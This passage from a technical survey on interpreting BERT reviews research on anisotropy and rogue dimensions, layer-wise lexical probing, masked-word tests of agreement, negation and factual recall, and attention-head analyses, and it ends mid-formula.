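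$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

At layer 11 of BERT-base, pairs of random words had an average similarity of 0.51, and a single coordinate out of 768 contributed 88% of it. In word2vec, the largest contribution from any one coordinate was 3%. Timkey and van Schijndel called such dominant coordinates "rogue dimensions".

One of them can distort how similar two words appear. Suppose, for example, that the vectors are (10, 1, 0) for "penguin", (10, 0, 1) for "treaty" and (2, 1, 0) for "bird", and that only the last two coordinates reflect meaning.

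| Pair | Cosine, all coordinates | Cosine without the first |
|---|---|---|
| penguin – treaty | 0.99 | 0 |
| penguin – bird | 0.93 | 1 |
| bird – treaty | 0.89 | 0 |

The first coordinate is large, so every pair of words looks similar. It also varies between words, which changes the similarity ranking and makes "penguin" appear closer to "treaty" than to "bird". Subtracting the average similarity between random words, as Ethayarajh did, helps correct the inflated similarities but not the ranking.

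Both problems occur in BERT. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11, the similarities computed from the other 767 accounted for only 4.6% of the variation in the original similarities, compared with 99.9% at layer 0. They also found that Ethayarajh's results were very sensitive to these coordinates, so much of the fall in self-similarity with depth may be due to a few coordinates in each vector.

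The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity have less influence on the models' predictions. Setting them to zero in the final layer of the models GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predicted words. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, so its outlier coordinates are not simply noise. Their values often depended on whether a token was a full stop or the first token of the input.

The simplest correction is to standardise each coordinate. With $\mu_i$ as its mean over a large sample of words and $\sigma_i$ as its standard deviation, the new value is

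$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Standardising the vectors improved their agreement with people's ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT. With standardised vectors, the last layers did as well as the middle ones or better, so some of the apparent loss of word meaning near the top came from the measure. Outlier coordinates affect a trained probe less because it can give them small weights. Li and Subramani used trained probes, so outliers are unlikely to explain why they found word identity harder to recover in higher layers.

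### Sentence position and numerals

A word's vector also reflects things that have little to do with its meaning. In *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019), Mickus and colleagues found that the vector depends on whether the word's sentence comes first or second in the input. Two uses of "bank" in the same sense can therefore have different vectors if one is in the first sentence and the other is in the second. BERT's segment embedding probably contributes, since it differs between the first and second text. Researchers who compare occurrences of a word need to keep the sentence position fixed or average over many examples.

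Information about position within the input mostly fades with depth. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a probe to predict the number of words in a sentence from the average of BERT's token vectors. The probe's accuracy fell from 91% at the first layer to 44% at the last. In the upper layers, the SEP token and full stops contributed most to the prediction. Averages that include these tokens may therefore reflect sentence length as well as meaning.

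The survey by Rogers and colleagues reports that BERT also represents decimal numbers poorly, and that systems trained on its vectors do not generalize to numbers outside their training data. This is partly because WordPiece can split two numbers of similar size into very different pieces. Grammatical number is much easier to recover. Probes by Mohebbi and colleagues identified whether a sentence's object was singular or plural with more than 82% accuracy at every layer.

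### General word meaning in the lower layers

Context can help show which sense of "bank" a writer intended, but some tasks need a word's general meaning, as a dictionary would give it. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of knowledge in BERT models for six languages. They ran each word through BERT in up to 100 sentences, averaged its vectors and used the result as a static embedding.

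The table gives some of their results by layer. Word similarity is scored by correlation with human ratings, and analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") by the share answered correctly. For translation, a program ranked possible German equivalents of a word, and the score is higher when the right one is nearer the top.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word similarity | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
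| English analogies | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| English–German translation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

In every single-layer comparison that Vulić and colleagues tabulated, one of layers 1 to 5 scored best. Averaging several lower layers worked even better, which suggests that information about word meaning is spread over them. Leaving CLS and SEP out of the average also improved the results. Using ten sentences per word worked nearly as well as using 100.

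These tests compared vectors by cosine similarity without standardising them, so outlier coordinates may have lowered the scores of the upper layers. Another task in the same paper avoided this problem by training a neural network to predict from two word vectors whether the words were synonyms, opposites or related in some other way. On that task too, including higher layers in the average stopped improving performance and sometimes reduced it. So the evidence that general word meaning is easiest to extract from lower layers doesn't depend on cosine similarity alone, although the size of the decline in the table may be misleading.

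With the best settings, the BERT vectors generally beat fastText's static vectors on tasks within one language, while fastText was better overall at matching words across languages. Ethayarajh had also found that static vectors from BERT's first layer could beat older static vectors. Their correlation with one set of human similarity ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for fastText and 0.19 for GloVe. A single vector per word evidently retains a good deal of meaning, even though it cannot distinguish the senses of "bank".

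### Concreteness, emotion and other human ratings

Psychologists have collected ratings of thousands of words for properties such as concreteness (how far a word refers to something people can perceive) and valence (how pleasant it is). In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes to predict 58 features of this general kind, including word frequency and how quickly people recognise a word. They tested every layer of five encoders, including BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTaV3-large, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

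Each word's vector was obtained in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and from an average over 50 natural sentences. Both kinds of context improved the predictions, and averaging over sentences worked best. Scores for isolated words peaked more sharply and in later layers, while the other two methods kept 80 to 90% of the best score across much of the network.

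When a word's representations were averaged across contexts, its frequency and other facts about its use were easiest to predict from relatively early layers, while concreteness, valence and social meaning were easiest to predict from later ones. This order was broadly similar across the ten models, and most similar among encoders and among decoders. However, the features overlap (common words tend to be familiar and learned young, for example), so a probe for one feature may partly be detecting another.

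Tikhomirova and Wulff also warn against taking word vectors from the last layer, which was never the best for any feature in any model by their main measure. That measure is a form of selectivity:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{sel}} = R^2_{\mathrm{real}} - R^2_{\mathrm{shuffled}}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions on new words and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating. Shuffled ratings contain nothing to learn, and the probes scored between −0.58 and −0.01 on them because they overfitted. Subtracting these negative scores from the scores on real ratings raises the result more for layers where the probe overfits more. A layer that scores 0.50 on the real ratings and −0.30 on the shuffled ones gets 0.80, while one that scores 0.55 and −0.05 gets 0.60.

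The choice of measure matters for encoders. The last fifth of their layers contained only 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain $R^2$, more than the 20% expected from an even spread. For decoders, the share was below 1% on both measures. The warning about late layers is therefore well supported for decoders, but the evidence is much weaker for BERT and its relatives.

### Two-sided attention in a decoder

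Feng and colleagues tested whether two-sided attention, which lets a model use later words as well as earlier ones, improves a decoder's representation of word meaning. They compared the 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared-Llama with a version that other researchers had converted to two-sided attention and trained further to fill in masked words. Two more versions then had contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching sentences closer together and those of other sentences further apart. The unsupervised version learned from unlabelled sentences and the supervised one from labelled pairs.

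Some tests used five-word sentences such as "the penguin ate the fish". A probe received the final vector of one word and had to predict whether another word in the sentence referred to something animate. The table also gives $R^2$ for concreteness ratings in context and Word-in-Context accuracy based on cosine similarity.

| Model | Object animate? (from first word) | Subject animate? (from last word) | Concreteness ($R^2$) | Same sense? |
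|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 94.2 | 94.4 | 0.66 | 61.8 |
| BERT-large | 93.2 | 93.9 | 0.67 | 67.9 |
| Sheared-Llama | 53.9 | 94.3 | 0.63 | 57.5 |
| With two-sided attention | 85.0 | 76.6 | 0.51 | 51.8 |
| With unsupervised contrastive training too | 94.4 | 95.7 | 0.63 | 62.9 |
| With supervised contrastive training too | 99.3 | 99.3 | 0.65 | 65.0 |

A probe given BERT's vector for the opening "the" could usually predict whether the object was animate. "The" has little meaning of its own, but its vector contains information about its neighbours, which helps explain why Ethayarajh found so much variation in the vectors of such words. The probe did little better than chance on the original decoder, where the vector for the first word cannot reflect anything that follows.

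Enabling two-sided attention raised that score to 85.0% but lowered the score for the subject, which comes before the probed word, from 94.3% to 76.6%. Feng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between later and earlier context. But BERT has two-sided attention without this weakness, so the drop more likely came from converting a model that had been trained without it. Contrastive training removed the weakness.

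The original decoder was already close to BERT on concreteness, although that test had only 87 examples. Feng and colleagues wrote that both contrastive versions beat both BERT models on Word-in-Context, but BERT-large is still ahead in their results. Its lead over the best version of Sheared-Llama is eight of the 280 test pairs, too few to settle which is better.

Two-sided attention raised the average similarity of random words in every layer, although Feng and colleagues had expected it to reduce anisotropy. Supervised contrastive training raised this similarity further, yet the models trained this way generally did best on the probing tasks. Vectors that are close together can therefore contain plenty of information that a trained classifier can use, even when their raw cosine similarities are hard to interpret.

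## What masked-word predictions show about grammar and facts

Most of the experiments so far trained a classifier on BERT's vectors or compared the vectors with one another. Researchers can also test BERT on its own training task by masking a word and looking at the probabilities that the MLM head gives to possible replacements. This takes no probe or labelled training examples, so a correct answer cannot come from something a probe learned.

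### Verbs and distant subjects

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns come between them. In "the penguins near the boat [gap] noisy", the verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A noun like "boat", which differs in number from the subject, is called an attractor. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is".

To run the test, a researcher masks the verb and compares the two forms. If $z_w$ is the MLM head's score for word $w$ before the softmax, and $c$ is the rest of the sentence, then

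$$\log \frac{p(\text{are} \mid c)}{p(\text{is} \mid c)} = z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$$

If BERT gives "are" a score of 9 and "is" a score of 7, "are" is about 7.4 times as likely as "is", and BERT passes. It passes even if it assigns most of the probability to past-tense verbs such as "were", leaving, say, 3% for "are" and 0.4% for "is".

In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) ran this test on three sets of sentences from earlier studies of LSTMs. The first set came from Wikipedia, and every noun between subject and verb was an attractor. BERT-base scored the correct verb form higher 97% of the time with one attractor and equally often with four, although only 254 sentences had four.

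BERT may have seen these sentences in training, since its training text included Wikipedia. Meaning can also reveal the answer, as in "the dogs near the tree [gap] loudly", where only the dogs could bark. In the second set, random words of the same part of speech and form therefore replaced the content words. Accuracy fell to 83% for BERT-base and 80% for BERT-large.

The third set consisted of hand-built minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The example sentence about the game comes from the test set, and the others are illustrations.

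| Construction | Example | BERT-base | BERT-large | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the guard laughs | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| Inside a reported statement | the driver said the guards laugh | 83 | 86 | 99 | 93 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | the guard near the boats laughs | 85 | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Across an object relative clause | the game that the guard hates is bad | 89 | 85 | 50 | 85 |
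| Reflexive pronoun across a relative clause | the guard that the drivers like hurt himself | 80 | 76 | 55 | 87 |

Goldberg warns against comparing the columns directly. BERT had more training text than the LSTM and could use the words after the verb. Goldberg also left about 23,000 of the 152,300 pairs out of BERT's test because its vocabulary split one of the verb forms into pieces. Even so, BERT did well on most constructions, and Goldberg concluded that it had probably learned real syntactic generalisations.

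Only 72 of the 383 nonsense pairs contained an attractor (a distracting noun), so they provide little evidence about whether BERT can ignore one without help from meaning. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, tested this one sentence pattern at a time. On nonsense sentences, BERT generalised well for simple patterns but failed with even one attractor. Its success on ordinary sentences therefore seems to depend partly on familiar combinations of words, as tests on "Jabberwocky" sentences suggested for the structural probes.

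Comparing two forms of one verb is also a lenient test. *Does BERT agree?* (2019), which covered 26 languages, instead compared all words of the right part of speech, an average of 1,468 per gap, and counted a word as correct if it had the same grammatical features as the original. *Evaluating German Transformer Language Models with Syntactic Agreement Tests* (2020) found that accuracy was lower with more distracting nouns and over longer distances.

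### Sentences from psycholinguistic experiments

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested BERT on sentences from experiments on human readers. In some experiments, people filled in a missing final word without time pressure. Others measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, which tends to reflect how well the word fits. Ettinger chose sentences in which the N400 does not seem to reflect information that people use when they have more time.

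One set of sentence pairs reverses who does what to whom. "Served" is a likely ending for "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had [gap]", but not if "customer" and "waitress" change places. BERT-large gave the verb a higher probability in the right order for 86% of items, and BERT-base for 75%. When Ettinger required the probabilities to differ by more than 0.01, these figures fell to 43% and 32%, although the average difference in people's answers was 0.23.

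BERT-large used both nouns to predict the verb. Its top five answers included the verb people chose most often in 37.5% of items, but in only about 20% when Ettinger replaced either noun with a vague word such as "one". Yet its top answer for the waitress sentence was "served" in both orders, so although it distinguished the two orders, it did not predict a better verb for the unusual one.

BERT also had trouble drawing inferences from one sentence to the next. In one two-sentence item, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves, then asks his neighbour if he can borrow her [gap]. BERT-large's top five answers were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment", all of which fit the second sentence but not the first.

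BERT's clearest failure was on negation. Ettinger used sentences about 18 nouns, with and without "not", to test whether BERT gave a higher probability to the true ending or the false one. Ettinger also used 16 contexts from a later experiment that distinguished sentences people might naturally say from less natural ones.

| Type of sentence | Example | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category, affirmative | A robin is a (bird/tree) | 100% | 100% |
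| Category, negative | A robin is not a (bird/tree) | 0% | 0% |
| Natural, affirmative | Most smokers find that quitting is very (difficult/easy) | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, negative | Most smokers find that quitting isn't very (difficult/easy) | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, affirmative | Vitamins and proteins are very (good/bad) | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, negative | Vitamins and proteins are not very (good/bad) | 0% | 0% |

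For all 18 nouns, the right category was among BERT's top five answers to the affirmative sentence. When it was not the top answer, the top answer was the noun itself, as in "a daisy is a daisy". So BERT reliably associates robins with birds, and "not" does little to weaken the association.

BERT did well on natural negative sentences, so this result does not show that it ignores "not" in every sentence. Ettinger suspects it did well because similar statements are more common in its training text. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (2022) cautions that psycholinguistic test sets are often too small for firm statistical conclusions. A score of 0 out of 18 is very unlikely to be chance, but each percentage for the natural sentences comes from only eight contexts.

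BERT's prediction of "bird" for "a robin is not a [MASK]" may not be a mistake. BERT learned to predict what people write, and few people would write "a robin is not a tree". The N400, a brain response, is also insensitive to negation in these sentences, although people know which ones are true. The safest conclusion is that BERT's probabilities are a poor guide to whether a statement is true.

### Facts as sentences with a gap

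BERT's training text contains facts as well as grammar. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked how many of these facts it could recall without further training. Their benchmark, LAMA, draws mainly on databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). The conversion into a test question has four steps:

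1. Write one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]".
2. Insert the subject and mask the object, which gives "Dante was born in [gap]".
3. Rank about 21,000 candidate words by the probability the model gives them.
4. Count the fact as known if the top word is "Florence".

LAMA leaves out answers of more than one token. The main score, precision at one (P@1), is the share of correct top answers, averaged first within each relation and then across relations. With $R$ for the set of relations, $F_r$ for the facts of relation $r$, and $\hat{o}(s,r)$ for the model's top answer for subject $s$,

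$$\mathrm{P@1} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in F_r}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{o}(s,r)=o\big]$$

Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with two main baselines. The first always gives the most common answer for each relation in the test data. The second is a relation extractor, a program that builds a database from text. It received a sentence expressing each test fact, along with help matching names to database entries. T-REx, the largest source of test facts, covers 41 relations from Wikidata. ConceptNet contains common-sense statements, and the SQuAD questions used make sense without their original paragraph.

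| Source of facts | Facts | Most common answer | Relation extractor | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
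| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | – | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

BERT-large roughly matched the relation extractor on T-REx, and Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might become an alternative to databases extracted from text. But BERT-large's lead over always guessing the most common answer was 73 points on one-to-one relations, such as capital cities, and only about 2 points on many-to-many ones. On the SQuAD questions, a system that could search Wikipedia scored 37.5, about twice as high as BERT-large. The gap narrowed to 63.5 against 57.1 when the right answer only had to be in the top ten.

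LAMA marks some of BERT's reasonable answers wrong. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that a gap can have several correct fillers. For "birds have [gap]", LAMA's answer is "feathers", so BERT-large got no credit for "wings". It was also marked wrong for spelling an Australian politician's party "Labour" instead of "Labor". But Petroni and colleagues warned that a right answer may come from words that often occur together in the training text rather than from understanding.

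### Guessing from names

BERT may also have guessed some of the answers from the questions. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of two French-speaking actors. Asked for the native language of Jean Marais, BERT-base correctly answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname looks Italian, it answered Italian. The correct answer for Marais is therefore weak evidence that BERT had stored anything about him.

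Poerner and colleagues removed questions with such clues in two stages. They first deleted any question whose subject contained the answer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by [gap]". This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then asked BERT about each part of a person's name, for example "Jean is a common name in the following language: [gap]". If the answer to the original question was among BERT's top three predictions, they deleted that question. They called the filtered set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

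On Google-RE and T-REx combined, the filters lowered BERT-base's score from 29.2 to 20.2 and BERT-large's from 30.6 to 23.0. The first filter accounts for 6.9 points of BERT-base's 9-point drop, so repeating a word from the question contributed more to the original score than predicting nationality from a name. The filters also delete questions whose answers BERT may have stored and leave in others that it could answer from the relation alone, so 20.2 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on BERT's factual knowledge.

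In a further test, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a vector for the person or thing. They took these vectors from a model trained on Wikipedia's text and links and mapped them into BERT's embedding space. This version scored 29.1 before filtering and 28.2 after. BERT's layers could evidently use the new vectors well, but the facts may have come from the vectors instead of BERT's own weights.

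### Better prompts or better guesses

Defenders of the knowledge-base idea replied that LAMA's templates could fail to retrieve facts a model had stored. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a [gap] by profession", which is less clear than "Obama worked as a [gap]". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes LAMA's scores as a lower bound and reports that more varied prompts improved them significantly.

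In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx rose from 30.4% with the original templates to 39.5% with prompts mined from text and 40.4% with prompts found by automatic search. But they argued that the better prompts mainly made BERT more likely to give answers that were common in the test set. When the task was to find someone's place of work, BERT was right 40.3% of the time with "x was born in [gap]" and only 11.0% with "x used to work in [gap]", although only the second prompt is about work.

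Cao and colleagues tested BERT on prompts that masked the subject as well as the answer, as in "[gap] was born in [gap]". For more than half of the relations, BERT's answers without a subject correlated at above 0.6 with its answers with one. The prompt sets with the highest scores also had the subject-free answers closest to LAMA's answers.

Some of the gain probably comes from clearer wording. One original template, "x is [gap] citizen", is ungrammatical and scored zero. Its replacement, "x returned to [gap]", scored 43.6%. The new prompt is grammatical, but its meaning is further from citizenship, the relation it was meant to test.

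A model can raise its LAMA score by guessing common answers, because many of the test's facts have the same answer. Cao and colleagues therefore built WIKI-UNI, a test set with the same 41 relations in which each answer to a relation occurs equally often.

| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer is the most common one | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions to which BERT gives its own most common answer | 31.1% | 27.1% |
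| Questions BERT answers correctly | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT still gave the same answers most often, and its score fell by almost half. Cao and colleagues concluded that masked language models could not serve as reliable knowledge bases, and reached the same main conclusions with RoBERTa-large.

However, a program that always gave the most common answer would score 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT beats it by 8 points on LAMA and 15 points on WIKI-UNI. WIKI-UNI also asks about rarer answers, which may be harder. BERT's lower score on WIKI-UNI, 16.5%, is strong evidence that LAMA's original scores are misleading, but it does not show that all of BERT's correct answers are guesses. Some of that 16.5% may come from clues in names, which WIKI-UNI was not designed to remove.

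Two other ways of raising LAMA scores have similar weaknesses. Putting an example first, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", mostly helped BERT choose the right type of answer, such as a city, but not which city. Adding a relevant passage helped mainly when the passage contained the answer. When Cao and colleagues masked the answer in the passage, the passage still helped if BERT could infer the masked word from the surrounding text.

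### Negated and misleading questions

A reliable store of facts should also give different answers when the question changes. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or a similar word into LAMA's sentences. BERT-large completed both "birds can [gap]" and "birds cannot [gap]" with "fly". Its top answer stayed the same for 45% of the many-to-one facts in T-REx and 31% of those from ConceptNet. In other cases the answer changed sensibly, for example from "Toyota" to "Ferrari" when the question became who does not own Lexus.

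Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in BERT's training text. To test this, they trained BERT-base from scratch on artificial sentences about 200 subjects, with as many negative sentences ("x is not bad") as positive ones ("x is good"). For 30% of the subjects, the training text included only one of the two kinds. The model learned about 90% of the sentences in the training text, but correctly filled in only about 20% of those left out. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, it classified unseen sentences as true or false with 100% accuracy.

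They took this as evidence that negation is hard to learn from masked words alone. But the model did just as badly on new positive sentences as on new negative ones, so the experiment shows a general failure to infer unseen facts. Judging a whole sentence true or false is also easier than finding the missing word.

Their other experiment put a misleading word before the question. It used only questions that BERT-large had already answered correctly, so any wrong answer counts as a loss. The table gives the losses for many-to-one relations in T-REx, with examples for "Munich is located in [gap]".

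| Words placed before the question | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | Dinosaurs? | 22% |
| The answer to another question of the same kind | Somalia? | 48% |
| A wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly | Prussia? | 60% |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? … | 41% |

"Prussia?" would hardly mislead a person, and Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT was closer to matching patterns than to recalling facts. Part of the effect has a milder explanation, which is that a word at the start of an ordinary passage is likely to come up again, so BERT has good reason to raise its probability. The most damaging words were also ones BERT already ranked highly. Still, many of its correct answers were evidently only slightly more probable than a wrong one. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions*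 (2022) lists other studies in which language models gave inconsistent answers to paraphrases of the same question.

### Changing a name in a fine-tuned model

*What's in a Name?* (2020) found that changing a name altered 85% of BERT's coreference predictions, but it tested BERT-base models after fine-tuning, so the result does not concern masked-word predictions. For the coreference test, the researchers took 210 documents and replaced one person's name throughout each with up to 50 others of the same gender, one at a time.

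At least one replacement name changed the predictions in more than 85% of the documents. The share of predictions that changed could be much lower. If each new name had a 4% chance of changing any predictions in a document, and the chances were independent, at least one of 50 names would change predictions in about 87% of documents.

Replacing names should not affect the coreference model's accuracy, but F1 for the affected person was 76.5 with the original names, 60.9 with the worst replacement for each document and 87.9 with the best. Neither the number of pieces in a name nor its frequency in the fine-tuning data clearly explained the differences, although researchers checked this only on other tasks. A question-answering model was much more stable, with F1 falling only from 82.0 to 81.9, but that test tried just ten names per question. The weakness may therefore come as much from the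 coreference model's fine-tuning as from BERT's original vectors for names.

### Predictions compared with probes

Masked-word tests can show that a model encodes information it does not use in its predictions. A probe could very likely detect the word "not" in BERT's vectors for "a robin is not a [gap]", but a high probe score for negation would not reveal that BERT still gives "bird" a higher probability than "tree".

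A correct prediction does not show how the model reached it. BERT might predict "are" because its vectors mark "penguins" as the subject, or because "penguins" and "are" often occur together. To tell which, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the predicted verb changes. López-Otal and colleagues excluded studies from their survey if they analyzed only a model's outputs, because such studies do not examine what happens inside the model.

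A wrong prediction is also hard to interpret, since the wording may be unclear or another word may be more common. The answer usually has to be a single token, which limits the possible questions, and RoBERTa's vocabulary would rule out different ones than BERT's. ModernBERT was also trained to predict masked words, so the same tests would work on it. But it was trained on far more text than BERT, so scores from 2019 are a poor guide to how it would do.

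Probes can test for knowledge that is difficult to express as one missing word. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the vectors of their names. The average errors were roughly 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, usually close enough to identify the continent but not the country. Another probe predicted whether two countries share a border. It was right for 85.6% of pairs with BERT-base and 87.3% with BERT-large, compared with about 50% on shuffled labels.

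The same probe scored 84.9% on word2vec's fixed vectors, and a probe with a hidden layer located cities better from word2vec's vectors than from either BERT model's. A model can evidently learn much of this geography from which place names occur in similar contexts, without BERT's layers.

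## Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights seem to offer a way to find out how BERT arrived at a masked-word prediction, which the prediction alone does not show. Each weight sets how much of one token's value vector a head mixes into the new vector for another token. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "penguins" while computing the vector for "eat", BERT may be relying on "penguins" to choose the form of the verb. But the weight describes only one step in one of 144 heads. It may be high for a reason unrelated to grammar, and it may barely affect the prediction.

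### Heads that follow one grammatical relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each attention head of BERT-base as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the head's prediction is the other word that gets the highest weight. They compared these predictions with hand-parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their baseline for each relation always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as one place to the right. The table gives the best head for some relations; "8-10" means head 10 in layer 8.

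| Link | Example | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | the → penguin | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | fish → eat | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | was → eaten | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition to its object | on → ice | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | penguin → colony | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
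| Subject to verb | penguins → eat | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some attention heads identify a syntactic relation far more accurately than guesses based on word order. Others do no better than such guesses. For example, always guessing the next word works as well as head 4-10 on pairs of nouns. No single head comes close to capturing a whole syntax tree.

Clark and colleagues also found a head that specializes in coreference. For 65% of expressions that referred back to something, head 5-4 put the most weight on a correct earlier mention. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a set of hand-written rules was right 69% of the time.

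Because BERT computes these weights itself, the links cannot come from something a probe learned. To find out how much syntax the heads contain together, though, Clark and colleagues did train a probe. It scores word $i$ as the grammatical parent of word $j$ from the weights in both directions:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that head $k$ puts on word $j$ when it computes the vector for word $i$, and $w_k$ and $u_k$ are the only trained parameters. This probe found the right parent for 61% of words, compared with 58% for a small network that received only GloVe vectors and the distance between the words. When the probe also used GloVe vectors to weight the heads, accuracy rose to 77%. Clark and colleagues noted that this is close to the structural probe's 80% and suggested that BERT's vectors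 contain little syntax that its attention weights lack. They acknowledged that the comparison is loose because the two probes predict different things. The 77% also depends on the GloVe vectors, and attention weights alone beat the small network by only three points.

Htut, Phang and colleagues ran similar tests on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa (*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, 2019). The best head in BERT-large linked 86.4% of objects to their verbs, compared with 40.5% for always choosing the word at the most common distance and 12.9% for a BERT with random weights. They also built a tree from each head's weights by choosing the set of links with the highest total weight. Even though they gave this method the correct root, its trees were only slightly better than those made by linking each word to its neighbour.

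### Five patterns, and what fine-tuning changes

Most heads do not specialise in a grammatical relation. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, inspected tables of attention weights from BERT-base and sorted them by appearance:

- Vertical: almost every token puts its weight on the same few tokens, usually CLS and SEP.
- Diagonal: each token puts its weight on the one before or after it.
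- Vertical and diagonal combined.
- Block: tokens put their weight on others in the same sentence, when the input has two.
- Heterogeneous: the pattern varies with the input and has no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 tables of attention weights by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. In models fine-tuned on different tasks, between 32% and 61% of the tables were heterogeneous. They regard this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators. The limit does not cover all grammar, because many grammatical links join neighbouring words. When they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates all had diagonal patterns, so they could not tell whether these heads tracked grammar or just attended to neighbouring words.

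For six of the seven tasks, fine-tuning changed the attention weights most in the last two layers. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that these layers hold the task-specific features that improved the scores. But the weights in layer 12 depend on vectors from all the layers below, so small changes in those layers could add up to a large change in layer 12.

Htut and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large on grammaticality judgements had little effect on how well its attention heads tracked grammatical links. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the best head's score for clauses that serve as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. Every score they report for this relation matches a whole number out of 27. If there were only 27 examples, the best head got four more right, and choosing the best of 384 heads could easily produce a difference of that size.

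### Attention to SEP as a way of doing nothing

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to SEP. Their inputs were mostly 128 tokens long and contained two SEPs, so an even spread would have given the two SEPs about 1.6% of the attention.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to SEP lets a head do nothing. The softmax forces a head's weights to add up to one, so a head cannot switch itself off by setting them all to zero. Head 8-10, for example, links direct objects to their verbs, and for words other than nouns it puts most of its weight on SEP. Another possible explanation is that SEP collects a summary of the text for other heads to use. If it did, the heads at the SEP positions should spread their weight over many words, but they put over 90% of it on the two SEPs.

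"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) measured how much a slight change in each attention weight would alter BERT's loss on masked words. From layer 5 upwards, where attention to the separator token SEP becomes high, changing the weights on SEP made very little difference to the loss. This fits the idea that a head is idle when it attends to SEP, but it does not explain how a token with most of the weight can have so little effect.

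Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the missing factor, which is the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. A head's output for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

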